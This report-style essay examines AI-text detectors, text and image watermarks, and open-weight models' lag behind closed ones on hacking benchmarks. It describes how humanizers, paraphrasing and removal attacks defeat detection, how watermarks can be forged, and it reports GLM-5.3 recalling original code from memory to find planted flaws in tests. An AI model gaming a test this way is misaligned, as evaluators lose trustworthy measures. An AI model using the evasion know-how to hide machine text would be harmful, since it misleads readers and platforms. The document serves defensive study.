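| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% |

Rewording made text easier for three of the six detectors to catch. Dugan and colleagues have a plausible explanation for OpenAI's detector. The rewording model was a retrained version of T5, a language model from about the same time as GPT-2 and trained on similar data, so rewording probably made other models' text look more like the text the detector had trained on.

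RADAR lost less than four points to either alteration. It was trained against a paraphrasing program, so its training included many attempts to fool it. GLTR and Binoculars, which measure how predictable the words are, lost 31 and 36 points when some words were replaced with synonyms.

Every detector was vulnerable to at least one alteration. One of the other alterations cut Originality's detection rate from 85% to 9% but lowered GPTZero's by less than half a point. Attackers therefore have a much better chance of evading detection if they know which detector a school or platform uses, or can find out by submitting texts. Otherwise, they may choose an alteration that doesn't work against it.

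### Humanizers in 2025 and 2026

Companies now sell *humanizers*, tools that rewrite machine text, and promise that detectors will take the result for human writing. *DAMAGE* (2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that many existing detectors missed their output. The company behind Pangram ran the study and then trained a detector on humanized text. The detector remained effective even against humanizers that were not used in its training.

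*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts that AI had rewritten and a commercial humanizer had then processed. Each detector missed more than 96% of them. The test covered only abstracts and one humanizer, but a buyer who relied on the encouraging 2025 result would have been badly misled.

*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) makes a broader comparison of 11 commercial humanizers on a public leaderboard in October 2026. Seven commercial detectors had scored how likely each tool's output was to be human. Nine tools averaged 60% or higher, and the other two averaged below 20%. Most humanizers on sale therefore seem to work reasonably well against current detectors, though a customer could easily pay for one that doesn't.

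Humanizing text can also damage it. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived, and each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, but even counting only numbers and names, ten tools altered at least a fifth of the documents. This is a nuisance for a student or forger who needs the details to be right, but hardly matters to a spammer. The tools that evaded detectors best did not clearly do more damage, so attackers don't seem to face a strict choice between accuracy and evasion.

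In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used 92 human-written passages from US government agencies. Each passage also had an AI rewrite in a deliberately machine-like style and humanized versions made with a freely downloadable model. Four detectors, including RADAR and Binoculars, had AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.69 when separating the originals from the humanized versions.

Three of the four detectors already did poorly on the AI rewrites before humanizing, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.57, and did slightly better afterwards. They had trouble with the text itself, rather than with the humanizer's changes. Only RADAR did worse after humanizing, with its AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. The training that had protected it in *RAID* helped little on the newer material.

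The fifth detector was Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between options. Wang and colleagues asked it who had produced each text. Without training for this task, it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on the AI rewrites and 0.86 on the humanized versions. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 57% of the humanized passages, compared with 5% to 20% for the other detectors. But at its ordinary threshold, it labelled 24% of the human originals as machine-written, which would make it unusable for accusing anyone.

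### Training against rewording

The most promising results come from detectors trained partly on reworded text. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) compared detectors trained on unaltered text, on text reworded once, and on text reworded twice. Detectors trained on unaltered text did well on unaltered test texts but much worse on reworded ones. Those trained on text reworded once performed well on all three kinds. Training on a second round of rewording improved results very little.

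This makes the defence fairly easy to build, since its makers don't need to imitate every possible chain of edits. But the test used the same kind of rewording as the training, so it doesn't measure how well the detectors would do against a new humanizer.

Other methods try to make better use of the evidence that remains after paraphrasing. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) filters out the parts of a text that look clearly human and tests the rest, which made existing detectors more robust to paraphrasing. *WaveDetect* (2026) treats a text's scores as a signal and analyses its frequencies, as an engineer might with sound. It lost less accuracy on paraphrased text than the detectors it was compared with, and training it on the relevant subject matter helped further.

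A detector can also adapt after an attack has begun. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), which reviews such defences, reports that adaptation raised the score of Ren and colleagues' detector on adversarial text from 24.1% to 90.5%. This adaptation needed no preparation before a release.

Experienced readers are another option. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users are accurate at spotting AI-written articles, including paraphrased and humanized ones. A newspaper could ask a few of them to check doubtful submissions, but they could not keep up with a platform that gets millions of posts a day.

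### The limit on any detector

All of these results concern particular detectors, and someone might build a better one. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* proves a limit that applies to every detector, because it depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest gap that any yes-or-no test can produce between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. If the best test flags 55% of machine texts and 15% of human ones, TV is 0.4.

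It follows that a detector's detection rate can never exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. With a TV of 0.4, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 41% of machine texts, and one that wrongly flags 10% can catch at most 50%. Averaging the highest possible detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

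For a TV of 0.4, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.82. Such a detector would catch at most 41% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones, so it would be of little use to a university that must avoid false accusations. To catch 90% at the same false-positive rate, the TV would have to be at least 0.89.

Rewording can bring machine text closer to human text. If it reduced the total variation distance (TV) between them from 0.9 to 0.4, the highest possible AUROC would drop from 0.995 to 0.82, and no amount of preparation by defenders could restore it. Rewording can also increase the distance if the rewording program writes less like a person than the original model did. This is one reason rewording made detection harder in some of the *RAID* results and easier in others.

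The formula is correct, but it matters in practice only if TV is small, and nobody can measure TV directly for real writing because there are too many possible texts. The same study estimated it for GPT-2 by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and comparing the patterns of those groups. The estimates fell as the model got larger, which supports the worry that better models will be harder to detect, but five groups of words leave out most of the information a good detector uses. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that TV is still large for current models, at least before their text is reworded.

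The limit also depends on what information the detector has. Stored-output matching largely avoids this limit, because the provider may be able to tell whether a text resembles one of its stored outputs even if the writing is indistinguishable from a person's.

### When there are many texts

The limit applies to judging one text at a time, and several texts from the same source are easier to judge together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* calculates how many a detector needs. For independent texts, the number grows at least in proportion to:

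(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of texts needed for the same AUROC. If 20 posts were enough to identify an automated account at a TV of 0.4, it would take about 80 at 0.2 and 320 at 0.1. Rewording slows detection, but a defender with enough texts can still detect any difference that remains.

In one of the study's experiments, giving a simple word-counting classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. In another, paraphrasing lowered detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to judge than short ones. These tests used older generators and an ordinary paraphraser, so the size of the gains may differ with current humanizers.

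Whether this helps depends on how much text is available from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* gives the example of a Twitter account that may be automated, where it is easy to collect many posts. A search engine ranking sites with hundreds of articles also has plenty of text, but an employer with one cover letter or an editor with one article from an unknown writer does not.

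Even a platform with millions of posts has to know which ones come from the same source. If a propagandist spreads posts over many accounts, the platform must first link the accounts by other means, such as their posting times. The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent. A detector gets less evidence from posts that repeat the same talking points than from the same number of posts on different subjects, so it needs more of them.

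### What extra time can and can't do

A release delay helps against rewording only if defenders use it to train on reworded text. The developer could give detector makers samples from the withheld model, and they could run those samples through the humanizers already on sale and train on the results. If they train only on unaltered samples, their detector may be excellent on release day but fail on text that has been run through a humanizer.

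Much of this work doesn't require the withheld model. The rewording program leaves its own style on the text, so detector makers can learn a lot by rewording the output of models that are already public. Holding back a generator also doesn't stop someone from releasing a better rewording program soon after the detector is ready.

Attackers can also test their text against the finished detector. In the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, the detection rate fell from about 92% to 80% when the attacker could see the detector's scores for ten reworded versions of each passage and keep the one that best evaded it. If the ten results had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 43% (0.92¹⁰). Versions of the same passage apparently tend to be caught or missed together, which limits how much repeated attempts help. More targeted methods are stronger, and Wang and colleagues cite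 research in which rewriting guided by a detector evaded even robust detectors.

Defenders can make it harder for attackers to test paraphrases against a detector by keeping the detector private, limiting how many texts each user can submit, and watching for many versions of the same text. Krishna and colleagues recommend similar limits for detectors that match text against a provider's stored outputs, where attackers can't build a copy of the database. Secrecy is harder for a company that sells its detector to the public, and it also makes it harder for outsiders to check for false positives.

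A longer delay doesn't extend the detector's advantage. Suppose detector makers need a month to train on reworded samples, and attackers need a week with the finished detector to find a humanizer that beats it. The detector's advantage over those attackers lasts a week whether the developer waits one month or six. Retraining the detector faster after a successful attack would protect people for longer than adding five months to the delay.

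## Whether watermarks survive removal

The operator's secret key produces a watermark's pattern, and a program with that key can look for the pattern in text from any model that uses the key. Unlike ordinary detectors, the program doesn't need to learn how a new model writes, so a developer that installs a watermark before release should be able to recognise the model's output from the first day. But people can reword a text or alter an image afterwards, and the watermark helps only if enough of the pattern survives.

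### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the favoured-word method that much later work builds on. Before the model picks each word, a program uses the secret key and the previous word to choose a new list of favoured words, then adds a fixed amount, δ, to their scores. A detector with the key can later reproduce every list and count the favoured words in the text. Models pick tokens rather than whole words, but the principle is the same.

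Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran tests with δ = 2, which multiplies the odds of a favoured word over an unfavoured one by about 7.4. If two words each have a 50% chance and only one is favoured, its chance rises to 88%. If the model is almost certain of the next word, such as "Obama" after "Barack", adding δ makes hardly any difference. This keeps the model accurate, but predictable text, such as a famous quotation or much computer code, therefore contains little evidence of the watermark.

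The detector then compares its count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of favoured words in the text, T is the number of words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each favoured list. An unmarked text should contain about γT favoured words. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text if z is above 4, which happens by chance in about three of every 100,000 unmarked texts.

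Suppose a text has 200 words and each list covers half the vocabulary. Chance would give about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A detector that counts 140 gets a z-score of about 5.7 and flags the text. Suppose someone then replaces half the words at random. The 100 surviving words include about 70 favoured ones, and the 100 new words include about 50 by chance. The total is now about 120, the z-score falls to about 2.8, and the detector misses the text.

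The watermark is weaker, but a detector can still find it in a longer text. If 60% of the words in an 800-word text are favoured, the detector counts 480 of them, when 400 would be expected without a watermark, and z is again 5.7.

Real replacements weaken the watermark more than this, because each list depends on the previous word. Changing one word therefore also scrambles the list for the next. If the replacements fall at random, only about a quarter of the words are unchanged and follow an unchanged word. The favoured share then drops to 55% and z to 1.4, and the detector would need about 3,200 words to bring z back to 5.7.

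Light editing damages the watermark much less. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a strict version, in which the model uses only favoured words, and an attacker who knows every list of those words. Changing 200 words of a 1,000-word text in the most damaging way would still leave z at about 6.3. When they tested the ordinary version on unedited 200-token passages, the detector caught 98.4%. The misses were typically passages that the model had memorised from human writing, where it had little choice of words.

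### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the best-known watermark in commercial use, which Google DeepMind designed to avoid any loss of quality. To choose each word, SynthID-Text draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, it uses a secret key and the last few words to score every candidate 0 or 1. The higher score wins, with ties broken at random.

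Suppose the model assigns "grey" and "overcast" equal probability, and a one-round tournament draws two candidates. Both will be "grey" a quarter of the time, both "overcast" a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. If the key gives "overcast" the higher score, "overcast" wins whenever it is drawn, which is 75% of the time. The key may give "grey" the higher score after a different run of words, so overall the model uses each word about as often as it would without the watermark. A detector with the key recalculates the scores of the words in a text, which average about 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text.

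Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, found no loss of quality, and adopted the watermark for Gemini. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced that new Claude models would use a version of this watermark.

A watermark is harder to detect if it must not reduce the quality of the text. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector identified only 39% of unedited 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of unedited 400-token passages. On computer code, the detector was barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57.

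Other tests gave widely different results. *SAMark* (2026) reports that SynthID-Text was detectable in 99% to 100% of unedited texts, while *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports 20%. Both low results came from the same research toolkit, MarkLLM, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the scores rather than the trained detector that Google also provides. The commercial systems may therefore do much better than the low figures suggest, but nobody outside the companies can run the same test on them.

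In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used ordinary prompts to test whether Claude's text was watermarked. He asked the models to finish sentences with one of four words and checked whether the digits just before the choice shifted it in a consistent direction. His first ten attempts found nothing in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, but a redesigned test found a clear pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no pattern in September but did in November, after Anthropic had listed it as marked. Claude Haiku 4.5, also newly marked, still showed none. The results make a watermark the most likely explanation for the pattern, though only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

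SynthID-Text may also weaken as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves the tournament fewer real choices. Even so, watermarks avoid the sudden failures that ordinary detectors suffer when a new model appears.

### Removing watermarks from text

Watermarks survive changes to individual words fairly well. *VOW* (2026), which proposes a watermark of the same general kind as Kirchenbauer's, reports a test of six watermarks in which a program replaced 30% of the nouns, verbs and similar words with synonyms. Given enough text, the detectors for four of them still caught more than 85% of the altered samples.

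Paraphrasing by a language model damages watermarks far more. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna reworded the same kind of text, none of the watermarks could be reliably detected, and VOW's detection rate fell below 10%. The detectors had a nominal false positive rate of 1%, so an unusually strict threshold doesn't explain the poor results.

Three other studies from 2026 also found large losses:

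- In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 SynthID texts in which the detector had found one. It removed Kirchenbauer's watermark and a variant called Unigram from every text.
- In the main tests in *SAMark*, attacks cut the detection rate for SynthID-Text from almost 100% to between 23% and 53%.
- *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) introduced a watermark for models made up of many specialised parts. After paraphrasing, its detector caught 35% of the texts from one open-weight model and 57% of those from another.

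Some evidence of a watermark can survive a paraphrase, but how much survives depends on the watermark, the rewording and the length of the text. These results are more consistent than those for unwatermarked text, where rewording sometimes made detection easier. A paraphrasing model may have its own recognisable style, but it chooses words without the key, so they match the watermark's lists of favoured words only by chance.

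Researchers are trying to get around this by hiding the watermark in the meaning of sentences, which paraphrasing is supposed to preserve. *SAMark* takes this approach, and its detector held up better than those for ten other watermarks under most of the attacks.

Sturdier watermarks also have drawbacks. The review *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) says that meaning-based watermarks require extra computation while the model generates text, and that robust watermarks are easier to forge. If a watermark survives heavy editing, someone can change what a text says and still pass it off as the model's work. The risk of forgery is also a reason to limit public access to a detector. In one experiment in *VOW*, an adversary who could learn enough from the detector's answers produced 1,000 texts without the key, and the detector accepted all of them as watermarked.

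### Removing watermarks from images

Image watermarks have done badly against deliberate removal. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested one attack on seven leading watermarks. The attack needed no knowledge of how a watermark worked and no access to its detector. Two of the seven, which affect the structure of a picture as well as its fine detail, had withstood earlier attacks of this kind. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43% of images.

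According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, the method also worked more than half the time on images from commercial systems, including images with Google's SynthID watermark.

Kassis and Hengartner consider a watermark useless once detection falls to 43%. That seems right for a newspaper checking one photograph. If the results were independent, a platform that sees ten such images from the same account would have a 99.6% chance of catching at least one, but images altered in the same way probably tend to go undetected together. The other watermarks were detected less than 43% of the time, so the platform's chances would usually be lower.

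A public contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, called "Erasing the Invisible", gave similar results. Entrants received 300 marked images in each of two tracks. In one they knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used, and in the other they knew nothing. The organisers scored them on how many watermarks a detector could still find, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and on how good the images still looked. The winners, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, got these results:

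| Place | Still detectable, method unknown | Still detectable, method known |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Second | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| Third | 8.7% | 12.7% |

Keeping the method secret gave the watermarks hardly any protection. Even the entry that came fifth of 65 removed one type of watermark from all 150 images that carried it, according to *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025). Entrants could submit up to five times a day and see their scores, which is more feedback than most attackers would get from a company's private detector. But the attack in *UnMarker* worked without any feedback, so keeping the detector private is unlikely to prevent removal.

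### Why no watermark can be permanent

Someone might still invent a much better watermark. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that there is a limit to how good it could be. They call a watermark *strong* if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably damaging the content, and *weak* if it survives only certain kinds of change. Their theorem says that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

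1. **The attacker can judge quality.** Given a prompt and an answer, the attacker can tell whether the answer is as good as the one the model gave.
2. **The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality.** A series of these changes must also be able to lead from one good answer to a wide range of others in a reasonable time.

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the original. A student who wants a good essay on the French Revolution will be content with any essay that would get the same grade. Most prompts have an enormous number of good answers, and only a small share of them can carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would flag many good answers that people had written. An attacker who keeps making small changes, and rejects those that lower the quality, will almost certainly end up with a good answer that is unmarked. This works on any watermark,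 and the attacker doesn't need the key.

The first assumption is reasonable for ordinary prose, because the watermarked model can rate answers itself and judging an essay is usually easier than writing one. The assumption is weaker where quality depends on facts the judge can't check. Commercial humanizers introduce errors, so a forger who needs every name and figure in a document to be right has a harder task than the student. The forger's attack is slower and riskier, but still possible.

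The second assumption, that small edits can reach enough of the good answers, is harder to test. Someone can probably turn one decent essay into a very different one through many small edits without ever making it bad. In a mathematical proof or a sonnet, changing one line may spoil the whole, so small edits may not reach some good answers. But when a prompt has very few good answers, the model has few choices in which to hide a watermark. The uncertain cases are in between, and I know of no way to measure for real writing whether the assumption holds.

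Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on three text watermarks. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for Kirchenbauer's watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the third. All three averages ended below 1.645, a lenient threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, with average scores of −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those scores cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded. The experiment used one fairly small model from 2023, but Zhang and colleagues expect better models to make both assumptions easier to satisfy.

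The theorem is a reason to doubt that a longer delay would produce a watermark that nobody can remove. It doesn't show that removal takes little compute, and its general method may be slower than one designed for a particular watermark. The paraphrasing results are better evidence of what an ordinary attacker can do today.

### People who don't remove the watermark

Many people will paste a model's answer without changing it, and a weak watermark can identify that text. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, and can help developers keep machine-written text out of the data they train new models on.

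Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays written by a watermarked model, 800 of them unchanged and 200 paraphrased. If the detector catches 90% of the unchanged essays and 5% of the paraphrased ones, it finds 730. Such a detector would be very useful to a university, but much less useful against an organised propaganda campaign, whose members have good reason to paraphrase everything.

Watermark detectors can have very low false positive rates because these depend on chance matches with a key rather than on how people write. In *VOW*, a threshold expected to wrongly flag ten of a million unmarked texts flagged six, and the detector still caught 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens. This required influencing the model's word choices more strongly, which made the writing less natural by an automated measure and lowered the model's score on a coding test from 55% to 50%. Low false positive rates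 aren't guaranteed, though. One of the older watermarks flagged 136 texts at the same threshold, and the SynthID setup in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* had a false positive rate of 5.4%.

Even a correct watermark detection shows only that a model helped produce a text. Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A teacher or editor can't tell from the watermark whether the ideas came from a person.

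We also don't know how many users will stay careless once they know about the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues report that within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool said to remove the watermark had collected more than 10,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the software-sharing site GitHub. Although nobody had published evidence that the tool worked, its popularity suggests that many people would remove the watermark if it took one click.

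### The legal duty to mark AI content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video, and to make the content detectable as AI-generated. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reports that the new duties also apply to deployers, the organisations that use these systems.

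The law's watermarking duty depends on technical feasibility, cost, the limits of each kind of content and the state of the art, as Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) explain in *Watermarking*. This is sensible, given the impossibility theorem, but it lets a company comply by using a watermark that a paraphrasing program can remove.

About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed the accompanying voluntary code by the time the duty took effect. The code accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits signatories to provide detection. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the code's drafters settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussions with major providers. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. But Nemecek and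 colleagues could detect only 39% of SynthID texts at 200 tokens, so many passages just above the threshold may carry a mark too faint to find.

The EU law gave companies extra time to mark models launched before August. That period seems to have ended on 2 December 2026, when BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that further marking duties had taken effect. By then, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3, though it warned that some older models may not carry them reliably if customers change certain settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit it to one region.

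For images and other files, Anthropic attaches signed information about their origin instead of a watermark. Anyone can read this information with a free tool, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

### How much time a watermark needs

A developer should build and test a watermark before release, but this need not take long every time. SynthID-Text changes only how a finished model picks its words, so a developer with a working system should be able to add it to the next model quickly. Anthropic was able to add watermarks to models it had released long before, which supports this.

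Outside defenders need the detector more than they need the model, but Anthropic began releasing marked models in August, when its detection service was still being planned. Desyatirikov had no access to a detector for his audit. By December the service was in private preview for regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and some others. For at least part of the autumn, therefore, most of the people likely to need a detector couldn't check the marked text in circulation. A delay would have helped them only if Anthropic had used it to give them the detector first.

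This may be a problem mainly for the first marked model. Desyatirikov found similar patterns in four Claude models, as we would expect if they share a key. If they do, a platform with the detector for one model may need nothing new for the next, in which case delaying the next model's release would give the platform no extra protection.

Each provider watermarks text with its own method and key. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no shared detection service exists, so a newspaper with a suspicious article would have to ask every company separately. False positives add up when many detectors check the same text, but Kirchenbauer's threshold is much stricter than the usual 1%. At that threshold, 20 independent detectors would together wrongly flag a human-written article only about 0.06% of the time. A shared service could therefore work without falsely accusing many people, provided that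 the texts were long enough to meet the stricter threshold.

Open-weight models are a more serious gap. SynthID-Text and Kirchenbauer's method both add the watermark while the model is choosing its words, so whoever runs a downloaded model can leave the watermark out and have nothing to remove. Once such a model is good enough for propaganda, a propagandist can use it to produce unmarked text, however long the developer of a better, watermarked model delays its release.

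## How soon an equivalent model appears elsewhere

A release delay stops protecting people once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. In 2026, several groups measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking, and most of their estimates were between four and seven months.

### Matching scores to release dates

A *capability lag* is the time by which one group of models, usually open-weight ones, trails the best closed models. To measure it, testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the closed model that scored about as well, and compare the two release dates. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. The lag was 131 days, or 4.3 months.

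Other tests match GLM-5.2 to different closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agrees with AISI about hacking but puts the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index of test scores, on which GLM-5.2 matched the more recent GPT-5.4. These are the lags, using release dates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models:

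| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Its release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks and CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

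The lag also depends on when you measure it. If an open-weight model is four months behind when it comes out, and nobody releases a better one over the next two months, the lag grows to six months.

### The main estimates

AISI published its estimate in July 2026. The 70 short tasks each test a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest suit people with some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also tested the models on attacks against simulated networks. These included The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company, which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had completed. AISI thinks this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

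On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. The 2026 estimate is also based on only two models, so the lag may have narrowed less than estimated.

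AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because they cover few networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months behind the best can handle tasks a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did better than the trend predicted.

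CAISI combines different tests with a statistical method called item response theory, which gives each model a score for ability and each task a score for difficulty. This lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, though the result is less certain for a model that took only a few. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

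CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI called the next version, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September.

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than AISI does for GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. 4o4-ai cites a study with a similar estimate for an older model, GLM-5, which it put at 5.7 months behind based on the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete.

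### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement about the lag comes from measuring different skills. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. Two of the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.8% and 83.6%, so GLM-5.3 had no lag on this task. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, while the two closed models scored 78.0% and 76.5%.

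The apparent gap between models also depends on whether a tester counts the best attempt or the average one. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But its average attempt reached only step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

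Developers' own comparisons tend to favor their models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A model is less likely to have been trained on the answers to a private test than on those to a public one.

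Memory can distort hacking tests too. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which could help it notice what had changed. Irregular saw closed models do this as well, so it may affect the lag between closed and open models less than it affects their scores.

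The lag looks longer in Irregular's own attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It followed a progression that Irregular first saw in closed models eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2. But Irregular saw the same progression continue in closed models from 2026, so eight months is closer to an upper limit on the lag than an estimate of it.

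Tests also become outdated. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that using one set of tests for models from every period is a mistake, because each test belongs to a particular era. For example, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks in AISI's set of short tasks, so AISI couldn't use those tasks to tell whether an open-weight model that did equally well had really caught up.

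It is also unclear which date Epoch AI's figure counts back from. *The Epoch Brief* newsletter of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the best open-weight model as level with closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from the newsletter gives late March to late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, but counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before either existed. Only the first reading makes GLM-5.3 an equal of Mythos Preview.

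The studies disagree on whether hacking skills spread more slowly than other abilities. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its general index since January, which is shorter than its figure for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability. A developer planning a delay should therefore assume that any of these figures could be off by at least a couple of months.

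### What a lag leaves out

Models with equal scores can differ greatly in cost. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $1,000, an attacker could run about 80 such tasks on Claude or about 3,600 on DeepSeek. Someone looking for any weak target among thousands might prefer the cheaper model even if it were less capable.

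AISI tested models with simple surrounding software and limited each short task to 2.5 million tokens, which makes results easier to compare but understates what models can do. Recent models gain the most from a higher token limit, so the gap between old and new models may be wider than it appears on these tasks.

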